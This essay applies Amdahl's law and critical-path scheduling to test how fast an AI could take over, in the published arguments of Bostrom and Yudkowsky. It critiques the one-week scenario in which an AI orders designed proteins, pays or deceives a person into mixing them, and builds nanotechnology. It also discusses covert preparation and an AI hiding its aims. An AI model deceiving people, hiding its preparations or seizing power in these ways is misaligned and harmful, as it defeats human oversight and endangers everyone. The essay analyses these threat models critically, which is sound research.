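# Assumptions about how much of a plan faster thinking can shorten, in published arguments for rapid AI takeover

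## How the accelerable fraction limits the speed of a plan

According to several well-known arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence, an AI could overpower humanity quickly because it would think far faster than people or run as a vast number of copies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote some of the most widely read. Inferring the speed of events from the speed of thought requires a premise, seldom stated, about how much of a plan faster thinking can shorten. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would not necessarily finish its plan a thousand times sooner.

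The time saved by faster thinking depends on how much of a plan's duration is spent thinking. The whole plan speeds up by the same factor as the thinking only if it consists entirely of thinking. Most plans that change anything in the physical world also include steps that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as shipping goods, growing cells in a dish or waiting for concrete to set. A fast thinker can decide sooner what to order, but the delivery takes as long as before.

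*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes a method, developed for the chemical company duPont, for finding the jobs that determine how long a project takes. The planner draws each job as an arrow and joins the arrows in the order the jobs must follow. The chain that takes longest from start to finish is the critical path. A delay to any job on it delays the whole project, while other jobs have some slack. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, from the US government's audit office, also defines the critical path as the path of longest duration, which sets the earliest completion date. Kelley and Walker counted deliveries as jobs and gave each job a "crash" duration, the shortest time in which it can be done.

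### The formula and its ceiling

The accelerable fraction, f, is the share of a plan's calendar time, measured along its critical path, that faster thinking shortens. If the critical path would take humans 100 days, with 90 spent thinking (reading, designing, deciding) and 10 spent waiting for deliveries, f is 0.9. The speed factor, s, is how many times faster than a human the AI thinks.

With s = 10, the AI does the thinking in 9 days and still waits 10, so the plan takes 19 days instead of 100. Its compression, the human time divided by the AI's time, is 5.3. With s = 1,000, the thinking takes about two hours, the plan takes a little over 10 days, and the compression is 9.9. Thinking even faster cannot bring the total below 10 days. Those 10 days are the plan's residual time, the calendar time it would need if all its thinking took no time.

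In general, let T0 be the human time and T1 the AI's time. The thinking, f × T0, shrinks to f × T0 / s, and the rest, (1 − f) × T0, stays as it was. Adding the two parts gives T1, and dividing T0 by T1 gives

compression = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, the term f/s dwindles to nothing and the compression approaches a ceiling of 1 / (1 − f).

| Accelerable fraction f | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
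|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

At f = 0.9, raising s from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases the compression only from 9.9 to 10. Raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 at s = 1,000 multiplies the compression by about nine. So once a mind is very fast, disagreements about its exact speed matter much less than disagreements about f.

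A fast mind can use the wait to think. Subjective time, or time as the mind would count it, is calendar time multiplied by the speed factor. At s = 1,000, ten days of residual time come to 10,000 subjective days, or about 27 years. The AI could reconsider its plan many times in that period, but the delivery would still arrive on the tenth day.

### Where the formula comes from

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the idea that the future of computing lay in joining many processors together. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were data-management "housekeeping", which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, and he concluded that parallel processing could raise throughput by five to seven times at most.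 His paper contains no equations, but the formula that came later gives much the same answer: a sequential share of 20% limits the speedup to 5 times, and a share of 13% limits it to 7.5 times.

The arithmetic carries over to any stretch of time that divides into a part that shrinks and a part that does not. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies it to AI agents that write chip designs. If writing the design takes 20% of the time needed to get a change accepted, an agent twenty times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.235, against a ceiling of 1.25. (The 20% is an illustration and not a measurement.)

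A well-known objection to Amdahl's law applies less well to plans. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for programs in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was sequential. Amdahl's formula would allow roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson explained that Amdahl's argument assumes a problem of fixed size, whereas people with a bigger machine run a bigger problem in the same time. The fixed-size assumption is natural for a plan with a definite goal. An AI with spare thinking capacity could make its plan more detailed, or pursue several goals at once, but it would not reach the original goal any earlier unless the extra thinking produced a different plan with less waiting. Defenders of the takeover arguments rely on this exception, plan substitution, in their replies to critics.

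### Recovering a fraction that nobody stated

Authors who claim that an AI would do something quickly rarely give a value for f, but often give enough to work it out. Solving the formula for f yields

f = (1 − T1/T0) / (1 − 1/s)

Alan Karp and Horace Flatt introduced the equivalent calculation for computers in *Measuring parallel processor performance* (1990). It derives a program's sequential share from its measured speedup. A university lecture, *Performance Analysis*, gives the example of a program that runs 1.82 times faster on two processors and 4.71 times faster on eight. Both speedups give a sequential share of 10%, so f is 0.9. A second program also reaches 4.71 on eight processors, but its apparent sequential share rises from 7% to 10% as processors are added, a sign that coordinating them is taking more time. The calculated share therefore includes everything that failed to speed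 up, whatever the reason.

Suppose someone claims that an AI thinking a thousand times faster than people would finish a ten-year human project in a month. T1/T0 is then 1/120, and the formula gives f = 0.993. This is the implied fraction, the smallest accelerable fraction that would make the claimed compression true if the steps of the plan stayed the same. In this example, all but about a month of the ten years' work along the critical path would have to be thinking. If the claim includes no speed factor, the most generous assumption is that thinking takes no time, which makes the denominator 1 and gives f = 0.992. If the stated speed factor were only 100, the formula would give a fraction above 1, which is impossible, so the claim would be false unless the AI followed a different plan.

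*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes this kind of criticism of AI 2027, a forecast in which AI speeds up AI research by factors that rise from 25 to 250 and then 2,000. The post argues that factors this large require nearly every detail of the research process to speed up. The implied fractions are 0.96, 0.996 and 0.9995. Its author later agreed in the comments that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the forecast's milestones, which assume an AI competent at almost everything researchers do. That doesn't change the arithmetic, but broad competence is one argument that the fraction really is so high.

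### Three ways to misread the fraction

The accelerable fraction f is a share of time on the critical path, not of effort, so a project that is mostly design work can still have a low f. Kelley and Walker tested their method on a $10 million chemical plant, with 393 jobs and 156 constraints from design work and deliveries. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical, along with seven deliveries, three of which the company's ordinary schedulers had missed. Speeding up anything else would not have brought the completion date forward. *Linear programming*, an article from the Project Management Institute, makes the same point. Wang gives a present-day example in which faster design software saves no time because the design would have been ready before a mandatory review anyway.

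The formula can overestimate compression because, as Kelley and Walker found, more of a project's jobs become critical as planners shorten it. Suppose the 100-day plan above also includes a 60-day construction job that runs alongside everything else. At human speed, this job doesn't affect the plan's length. When the thinking shrinks to hours, the construction job becomes the longest chain, so the residual time is 60 days instead of 10 and compression is limited to a factor of 1.7. A value of f taken from the original critical path therefore gives only an upper limit on compression. The implied fraction is still valid because it is already a minimum.

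The fraction f belongs to one plan and changes when the plan does, so a second mistake is to treat it as a property of a goal or of a whole field such as biology or AI research. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a real example. The AI company Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, since 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. It rose eightfold, so the proportions cannot have been fixed, and people changed how they spent their time. Allowing for this, Kwa estimates that a researcher's output rose by a factor of about 2.5, somewhat above the limit of 2 for the old way of working. He also lists reasons why the factor might be under 2, including that AI may write longer code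 for the same purpose.

The critical post quotes a similar point from the AI 2027 forecasters. They imagine an AI that chooses experiments superbly but carries them out no faster than people do. In their example, better choices could more than double the pace of progress even if carrying out experiments takes half of the researchers' time. This is quite possible, but the gain comes from removing slow steps from the plan rather than thinking through the same steps faster. Whether it is enough to support a given claim depends on how many slow steps better choices can remove.

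Finally, a plan with a high accelerable fraction can still take a long time. With f = 0.99, a ten-year plan has a residual time of 36.5 days, and a hundred-year plan has a residual time of one year. A ten-day plan with f = 0.5 has a residual time of only five days, shorter than either despite its lower fraction. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives the example of drug development, where an AI might design the perfect drug candidate in seconds but the clinical trials would still take years.

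The difference between specifying an accelerable fraction and specifying a time limit for the physical steps matters most when nobody knows how long people would need. For a task that an AI is to finish in a month, the implied fraction is 0.992 if people would take ten years and 0.9992 if they would take a hundred. In either case, all the deliveries, experiments and construction on the critical path must fit into a month. That requirement is often easier to argue about than a fraction of an unknown total.

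### Faster minds and more minds

Some arguments for rapid takeover rely on the number of AIs instead of their speed. Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the collective kind as especially good at tasks that people can break into parts and complete in parallel. A faster mind shortens every step of thinking, including steps that cannot begin until the previous one ends, while extra copies shorten only the thinking that can be divided among them.

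Parallel computing has an exact version of this limit. Wenzel's *Performance Metrics* (2020) gives two lower limits on the time a job takes: the total work divided by the number of processors, and the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. In an example with 18 equal steps and a longest chain of nine, adding processors can at most halve the time. A single processor running twice as fast also halves it, and one running ten times as fast cuts it to a tenth, because a faster processor shortens the chain itself. Amdahl had this contrast in mind in 1967, when he wrote that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted without nearly equal gains in sequential speed.

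Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, applies the same reasoning to research by AI. He argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. AI copies also repeat one another's work, and making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. Trammell expects AIs to coordinate better than people, since new copies can start with identical knowledge and share their records directly. But such similar copies also share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

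Adding workers can also shorten some physical work, but only up to a point. Kelley and Walker mention a job that could use ten men in a space with room for five.

To see how speed and numbers combine, go back to the plan with 90 days of thinking and 10 of waiting, and suppose that 30 of the 90 days must run in sequence while the other 60 divide perfectly. With N copies, each thinking s times faster than a person, the plan takes

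10 + 30/s + 60/(s × N) days

A hundred copies working at human speed would finish the plan in 40.6 days, while one mind working at ten times human speed would finish it in 19. A hundred copies at ten times human speed would need just over 13 days, and adding a million more copies would save less than an hour and a half.

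## Minds that think thousands of times faster

Bostrom sets out the argument from speed in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). His simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a human brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. At 10,000 times human speed, he writes, an emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Milan quotes the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*.

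The case for such large speed factors rests on hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors, which run at about 2 billion cycles a second. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, and still arrives at 10,000 times human speed. Both comparisons concern only what happens inside a computer, so they support a value for s but don't determine f.

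### A thesis with and without experiments

A thousand years divided by a million is 8.8 hours, so the millennium fits into a working day only if the fraction of the work that speeds up by the full factor is exactly 1. This follows from Bostrom's wording, because "intellectual work" excludes anything that isn't thinking. Similarly, five years divided by 10,000 is 4.4 hours, so the thesis would take about an afternoon. But an emulation that never slept might need only the 10,000 or so hours that a student spends working, which would take it one hour and leave about three for waiting.

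A thesis in mathematics or philosophy can require little besides books, but an emulation would need them in digital form, because scanning a 300-page volume takes five minutes of real time even at a page a second. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists the speed of input and output as a separate advantage from the speed of internal processing, and notes that using it to interact with the world requires suitable sensors and actuators.

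A thesis in a laboratory science usually needs experiments as well as thinking. The table shows how long a five-year doctorate would take at 10,000 times human thinking speed, with different illustrative amounts of waiting on its critical path.

| Waiting for experiments | Time to finish | Compression | Subjective time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 hours | 10,000 | None |
| One day | 1.2 days | 1,500 | 27 years |
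| One month | One month | 60 | 830 years |
| Eighteen months | Eighteen months | 3.3 | 15,000 years |

One day of waiting removes most of the speedup from faster thinking. With eighteen months of waiting, the emulation finishes about three times sooner than a human student, and raising its thinking speed to a million times a human's would barely change that.

The waiting time in a real thesis depends on how long each experiment lasts and how many must be done in sequence. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) argues that every physical phenomenon has a time constant, which determines how long tests of it take. Simulation can be quicker when no new physical phenomena are involved. But searching for new physical properties generally takes longer in simulation than in reality, because the computer has to work at a finer level of detail than the phenomenon itself.

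The number of experiments is more open to dispute. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligence must form hypotheses, wait for results on physical timescales and accept that most of its hypotheses will fail. Extra thinking could still reduce the number of failures. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers an agent that speeds up while its environment doesn't. It has more time to reason between observations, so its decisions become better reasoned but less informed. For example, a fast-thinking emulation might need only ten well-chosen experiments where a student needs thirty. If each experiment took two weeks and depended on the one before, the emulation would still wait 20 weeks, compared with the student's 60.

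### The falling teacup

Bostrom then describes how the physical world would look to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. If a friend dropped a teacup, the mind could watch it fall towards the carpet for several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A cup that falls one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which would be an hour and a quarter of subjective time, somewhat less than Bostrom's figure.

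The image shows both how fast the mind is and how long it would have to wait for everything else. Suppose the shop's computer takes a tenth of a second to answer each message. The emulation then waits 17 subjective minutes for every reply and can exchange about four messages before the cup lands. A new cup delivered the next day would arrive 27 subjective years after the order.

Bostrom writes that a speed superintelligence would prefer to work with digital objects because the material world would seem so slow. It could live in virtual reality, work in the information economy and deal mainly with other fast minds. Even communication at the speed of light would be inconveniently slow. A signal takes 0.067 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which a mind running at a million times human speed would experience as 18.5 hours, roughly the length of a jet flight over the same distance.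 Bostrom suggests that fast minds that need to confer often might move into the same building.

Better technology may widen this mismatch. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2019) finds that computing is still far from its physical speed limits, while communication and sensing have already reached theirs. Minds living in a simulated world would also still need some physical steps. *From AGI to ASI* discusses a scenario of Hutter's in which such minds may notice only that the physical world outside is slowing down tremendously, but they still depend on that world for more computers.

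Bostrom proposes nanoscale manipulators for acting on the physical world. Small limbs can move faster because a system's characteristic frequency tends to be inversely proportional to its length. By that rule, a one-metre arm would have to shrink to a tenth of a millimetre to move 10,000 times faster, and to a thousandth of a millimetre to move a million times faster. *Superintelligence 5* describes being tiny or virtual as a partial remedy. That seems right, because a tiny arm moves faster but doesn't speed up the delivery of a parcel or the growth of a cell. Someone would also have to build the arm first, using slower tools.

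The post *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps* uses the slow-motion image to argue that AI poses a danger. A commenter objects that an AI that processes information ten million times faster than people need not be ten million times more capable, since it may have to act through physical processes that take human-scale time. The commenter asks for concrete things that a fast AI could do and people could not. Contests inside computers, such as electronic trading, are the obvious candidates, because a fast mind can make many moves there before a person makes one.

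### From fast thought to power

In chapter 6, Bostrom describes four phases by which a superintelligence without rivals might take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a later guide from the same reading group, summarises them. Readers can use Bostrom's descriptions to sort the phases by how much thinking each involves, though he doesn't do so himself.

| Phase | Thinking | Steps that take their own time | Duration Bostrom gives |
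|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality: people build an AI that can improve itself | Mostly human | Human research and its experiments | None |
| Recursive self-improvement: the AI redesigns itself | Designing better software | Obtaining or building computers | None in chapter 6 |
| Covert preparation: the AI gathers means while hiding its aims | Planning and technical design | Winning people over, earning money, physical work | None |
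| Overt implementation: the AI acts openly | Directing the work | Action and construction across the world | "Days or weeks" for one example |

Recursive self-improvement comes closest to pure thinking. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom concludes in chapter 4 that a fast or medium takeoff is likely, which by his definitions could take anywhere from minutes to years. He distinguishes thinking from physical work, saying that an AI's capability might double within seconds if the growth happens at electronic speeds, but that growth would take longer if it required building computers or factories. New chip factories normally take several years, but he expects superintelligence to shorten that delay radically by transforming manufacturing. This assumes either that most of the delay can be shortened or that the AI can avoid needing such factories, and he doesn't argue for either at that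 point.

During covert preparation, an AI could plan at full speed, but people would take as long as ever to read its messages, decide what to do and carry out its requests. Bostrom argues that a single accomplice's hands would probably be enough for this phase, since a superintelligence's power lies in its brain. Needing less help wouldn't make the help faster, because one accomplice still works at human speed and probably more slowly than a hundred would.

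The scenario gives a duration only for overt implementation. Bostrom imagines construction projects that cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing facilities, perhaps within days or weeks. Faster thinking alone cannot explain that estimate, which depends on how fast machines could copy themselves. If the project starts with one kilogram of self-copying machinery and ends with one kilogram on every square metre of the planet, the machinery must double 49 times. Finishing in two weeks would require a doubling about every seven hours, including the time to collect materials and energy.

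Bostrom writes that taking power through political processes, financial markets or existing weapons might be needlessly slow compared with building machines that operate at molecular speed. He also warns against fixating on the details of any scenario, because a superintelligence might find a shorter path than any that people can think of. This appeal to plan substitution is a good reason not to treat the residual time of one imagined plan as a minimum for all plans. But it doesn't indicate how short the shortest plan would be, and the four phases would make equal sense whether they took a month or twenty years.

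The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts that greater intelligence necessarily brings greater power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asks whether a superintelligence might have no more power over people than an elephant has over a mouse. This objection has less force against a speed superintelligence, which by definition has every ability that made humans powerful. But people gained power by using those abilities to farm, build and experiment, and much of that work took time for reasons other than slow thinking.

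### Yudkowsky on fast minds and slow hands

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) examines whether an AI could keep using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. In Section 3.3, Yudkowsky discusses whether technologies for sensing and manipulating the physical world would be a bottleneck for faster thinkers, and how large a one. He also includes this question in the outline he published alongside the paper, in *New report*.

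He starts from a point that favours speed, arguing that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because of a long series of discoveries that had to come one after another. Computers can run through such series extremely quickly. If people had made one statement every five seconds for 150,000 years, they would have produced about a trillion statements in sequence. A 2013 processor could carry out about a hundred times as many sequential operations in a day.

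He then considers the objection that fast thinking may be useless without fast sensors and manipulators. These have improved more slowly than computers, so if the trend continued, fast AI researchers would soon spend their time waiting for clumsy robotic hands to finish experiments. High-energy physicists already wait for particle accelerators, and he writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would merely be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Theoretical mathematics, by contrast, is limited almost entirely by the speed of human thought. The share of work that faster thinking could shorten therefore seems to vary a great deal between fields.

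Yudkowsky infers that researchers, not instruments, limit the speed of most research, because most laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep. In astronomy and particle physics, by contrast, researchers schedule every minute of their equipment's time. He argues that nobody has had much reason to develop faster instruments, and that a rational AI that had to wait for its instruments would invest in better ones.

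The test is good evidence about research at human speed, but it doesn't extend to minds that think thousands of times faster. A laboratory that is open eight hours a day could triple its equipment time by running around the clock. If researchers use the equipment for only a tenth of the working day, total use could increase thirtyfold. Beyond that, the speed of the instruments limits the research. Some of the slowest steps, such as growing cells, already continue overnight.

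Yudkowsky himself raises another difficulty. Better instruments take longer to build than better software takes to write, so they might set the speed of the whole process even if they are a very small part of it, as delayed neutrons do in a nuclear reactor. In the first self-sustaining artificial chain reaction, in 1942, about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. The reaction couldn't grow without them, so it doubled only every two minutes. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same rate of multiplication, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

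He replies that an AI might need few new instruments. If it could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, he argues, molecular nanotechnology (the proposed building of machines and materials by precisely placing atoms or molecules) would probably soon follow. He had earlier described such a route in a scenario lasting about a week. A superintelligence in the thirteenth century might need a long time to make advanced tools, but a modern one would already have access to protein synthesis, extremely fast cameras and vast stores of data. He compares it to a civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access, drawing every possible inference from its data and looking for the quickest way to get faster manipulators. He had developed this comparison in the story *That Alien Message*.

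The stored data could replace some experiments. However, a footnote to the section mentions some results in computer science suggesting that learners who can ask their own questions learn at fundamentally different rates from those who only see answers to others' questions. Yudkowsky counters with a strong case that people make very poor use of the evidence they already have. How far an AI could get on existing data therefore depends on whether that data contains the answers its plan needs.

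Overall, he thinks the physical world would hold back a fast thinker, but perhaps not for long. He finds it very plausible that, before an AI had nanotechnology, it would think faster than it could sense and manipulate the world. Yet the total time spent waiting "may not seem very large from outside". He also doubts that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, and expects better algorithms to matter more. In another footnote, he jokes about an AI that took over the world in four days and complains of having waited 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive. Those figures imply a speed factor of at least 1.8 million and a plan that consists almost entirely of residual time.

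This answer depends more on a time limit than on a fraction. Yudkowsky accepts that faster thinking can't shorten some steps, but bets that those steps take little time in total on the best available plan. He gives no figure for that total outside the joke, and the bet depends heavily on the route from proteins to nanotechnology, the only path to faster manipulators he names.

He ends the section by asking when an AI's actions would begin to outpace governments, which react in weeks or months, and individuals, who react in minutes or seconds. It is useful to compare residual time with these reaction times. A plan with four days of unavoidable waiting could be over before a government responded, but however fast the AI thought, there would still be four days in which someone who noticed could act.

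## The scenario of nanotechnology within a week

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, written several years before *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an extremely fast mind appearing in an otherwise ordinary human civilisation. He estimates that it could get from proteins to molecular nanotechnology in about a week. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. A Chinese translation dates the draft to 31 August 2006.

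Yudkowsky uses the scenario to reply to the objection that a fast mind would be harmless if its manipulators were slow. He calls this a failure of imagination, because no law of nature makes physical operations take seconds. Interactions between molecules take trillionths of a second or less. The engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would carry out more than a million operations per second, which would suit a mind running at a million times human speed. The AI would start without them, so Yudkowsky asks how quickly it could get them using the slow manipulators that already exist, including human hands.

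### The time budget

In this scenario, the AI first learns to design proteins, the chain-like molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. To do this, it must predict what shape each chain will fold into and how the folded protein will interact with others. It orders its designs from a commercial laboratory, which makes the proteins and sends them by courier. A person whom the AI has paid or deceived mixes them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that accepts outside instructions. The machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

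Yudkowsky thinks all this might take "on the order of a week", counted from the moment the AI becomes able to solve the protein folding problem. He gives a separate figure only for the laboratories' turnaround, which some advertised as 72 hours. He doesn't make clear whether that includes delivery, so the table below, which divides up the week's 168 hours, allows up to a day for the courier.

| Step | Time Yudkowsky gives | Hours of the week |
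|---|---|---|
| Becoming able to design proteins | None, because the clock starts afterwards | 0 |
| Designing the proteins for this plan | None | Less than 1 |
| Laboratory turnaround | 72 hours | 72 |
| Courier | None | 0 to 24 |
| Mixing, and every generation of machinery | None | About 72 to 96 |

Synthesis and delivery take up roughly half of the week. The other three or four days have to cover the hired person's work and all the building that follows. Yudkowsky doesn't say how many generations of machinery the AI would need. Each would have 14 to 19 hours if there were five, or seven to ten hours if there were ten, including any time for checking that the previous generation worked.

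Yudkowsky's scenario allows time for deliveries. At a million times human speed, the AI could do a century's thinking in 53 minutes, leaving more than 99% of his week for other steps. He equates the week to about 19,500 years of subjective time, some 8,000 of which the AI would spend waiting for the laboratory.

The estimate therefore depends little on the AI's thinking speed. At 10,000 times human speed, a hundredth of the speed he assumes, ten years of thinking would still take less than nine hours. One more laboratory order would add at least three days, however fast the AI thinks.

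Yudkowsky doesn't say how long people would need to develop nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Soares, refers to technologies that would probably take humanity decades, centuries or millennia. If nanotechnology would take people a century, developing it in a week shortens the work by a factor of about 5,200, which implies that faster thinking can shorten a fraction of 0.9998 of the work. If it would take people ten years, the factor is about 520 and the fraction is 0.998.

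The supplement also comes close to stating the premise behind such fractions. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could work out nanotechnology because doing so "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect the experiments and testing to take very long. They give no figure for how much of the challenge is cognitive or how long the testing would take.

### One order, with no second attempt

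Yudkowsky's one-week scenario allows time for only one laboratory order. His sequence has no step in which the AI waits for a result and corrects its design, and a second order would take up most or all of the time he leaves for building. If each order takes four days, including the courier, and everything else takes three, then each additional order that has to wait for the previous one adds four days to the plan.

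| Orders in sequence | Length of the plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 days |
| 2 | 11 days |
| 10 | 43 days |
| 50 | 203 days |

The AI could order a thousand variants at once from several laboratories, and if one worked, the 999 failures wouldn't delay it. It would be delayed if it needed the results of one batch to design the next. Yudkowsky's one-week scenario therefore assumes that, before placing its first order, the AI can work out by thinking and from existing data everything it would otherwise have to learn from earlier batches.

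He has since given a reason to expect few rounds. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, he argues that a mind much smarter than a human could learn from less evidence. In theory, each bit of new information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability. An AI choosing between a million equally likely hypotheses would therefore need at least twenty yes-or-no experiments, which would take 80 days if they ran one after another and each waited for a four-day order. But a single experiment that returned twenty bits of useful information could be enough, so this limit doesn't rule out a very short plan.

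How much an AI can learn from an experiment depends partly on the instruments that record it. Yudkowsky mentions no instruments in the 2008 scenario. He explains how the AI would send instructions into the mixture, but not how it would find out what was happening in the mixture. If the AI relied on a hired person's description of a beaker, it would not learn much from each attempt.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to the 2025 book, compares software with space probes. Software engineers experiment constantly because they lose little when an attempt fails. A space probe is very expensive to lose, so its builders spend a long time getting it right and pack as many experiments into it as they can. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to adapt similarly to slow tests, and to look for alternative pathways instead of waiting.

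This is a good argument that forethought can replace some attempts, but it is weaker support for a plan that allows only one. Engineers also test a probe's parts on the ground before launch, which takes calendar time, and they can draw on lessons from earlier probes. The AI in the scenario would be building a kind of machine that nobody had built before.

A plan with many steps is also unlikely to keep to a schedule that allows for no failures. If ten steps each had a 90% chance of working the first time, the chance that all ten would work would be 35%. At 99% each, it would be 90%. Just before describing the scenario, Yudkowsky warns that every added detail makes a story less probable, even though people often find detailed stories more convincing. A failed step might not stop the AI, which could repeat it or try something else, but the one-week schedule leaves no time for that.

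### The machines that build machines

Yudkowsky allots about half of the week to the later generations of machinery without saying how long any of them would take. Drexler's speeds don't help much with this because they are for finished machines. Suppose a molecular arm consists of a few million atoms and places one atom in each operation. At a million operations per second, it could place enough atoms for a copy of itself in seconds. The first such arm might take far longer to build, because the machinery building it would be cruder and slower.

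Living things provide better evidence that a few days might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day, and that some organisms copy themselves in under an hour. They add that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, can make an enormous variety of structures from coded instructions. Copying a working machine once every seven hours could be well within the range of what biology already does.

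In the scenario, however, each generation has to build a new kind of machine, which is harder than making copies. An alga that doubles in a day produces only more algae. How long the new kinds would take depends on how reliably each one worked when first built, which would have to be learned largely through laboratory work.

### An imagined route

Yudkowsky presents the scenario as an example of a fast route, not a forecast. He describes it as "strictly something I am thinking of", and says that if he had 19,500 years to think, he might find a better way, perhaps by having the AI pay for a faster courier or combine simple protein machinery with some existing technology. He compares the AI's task to breaking into a computer by chaining together several weaknesses, none of which would be enough alone, with the AI choosing another path if one is blocked.

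These caveats make it unfair to treat a flaw in the scenario as a refutation of his whole position. In 2021 he complained that people tend to treat any concrete example he gives as the linchpin of his worldview. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that their guess about nanotechnology isn't critical to the argument of their book, and the book's takeover scenario doesn't rely on it.

Even with its caveats, the scenario doesn't show that a week is enough. That would require a plan known to work in a week, and this one only might. If it failed, the next best plan could take ten days or ten years. A smarter mind might well find a better plan than the one in the scenario, but it can find a one-week plan only if one exists.

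Of the improvements he suggests, only the faster courier would save an amount of time that is easy to estimate. It would save a day at most and would not shorten the laboratory's 72 hours.

### Rapid infrastructure

The week ends when the AI has what Yudkowsky calls rapid infrastructure, defined as "means of manipulating the external world on a large scale in fast time". He thinks molecular nanotechnology would provide both the speed and the scale. Its basic operations are fast, and because its parts are atoms, which are available everywhere, it could copy itself and grow exponentially. He allows that other technologies might also work.

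Once the AI has nanotechnology, he writes, events happen on its timescale unless it prefers a human one, and it could rearrange the solar system unopposed. He allows time for laboratory work and a courier delivery before this point, but counts no physical delays after it. In effect, he assumes an accelerable fraction close to 1 for everything the AI does next.

His later figures don't support so high a fraction, because they imply that the AI would find its new infrastructure almost as slow as the courier. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the kind of technology Drexler describes could produce tiny factories that double in number every hour. At a million times human speed, the AI would experience each doubling as 114 years. They also cite a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that self-copying machines could black out the sky in less than three days, or about 8,000 subjective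 years. Light from the Sun would take 16 subjective years to reach the Earth.

The argument can hold despite this, because events only have to move faster than people can react, not as fast as the AI thinks. At one doubling an hour, the 49 doublings needed for the planet-wide construction discussed earlier would take about two days, much less than the weeks or months that Yudkowsky allows for governments to react.

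But he makes the stronger claim in the chapter that people will have lost before they finish thinking the words "I should do something". Hourly doubling can't produce a defeat within seconds of the first warning unless nearly all the growth has already happened unnoticed. So a defeat that looks instantaneous depends on how well the AI hides its preparations, and is weak evidence of how quickly it makes them.

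### A sudden strike and a long preparation

In September 2021, Yudkowsky drew a sharper contrast between ordinary life and sudden defeat in written comments on *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects AI's economic effects to build up gradually, so that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. In their published exchange, Yudkowsky says he mainly expects growth to stay at 5% a year until everybody falls over dead "in 3 seconds".

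Part of Yudkowsky's reason is that faster thinking does little for the ordinary economy. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he writes, and the rest of the time went to bureaucracy. He asks what good it would do to design one in an hour. This is the reasoning of Amdahl's law. If a vaccine took 300 days from design to use, cutting the design from a day to an hour would save only 23 hours. He expects such delays to hold back growth until an AI can act without anyone's permission.

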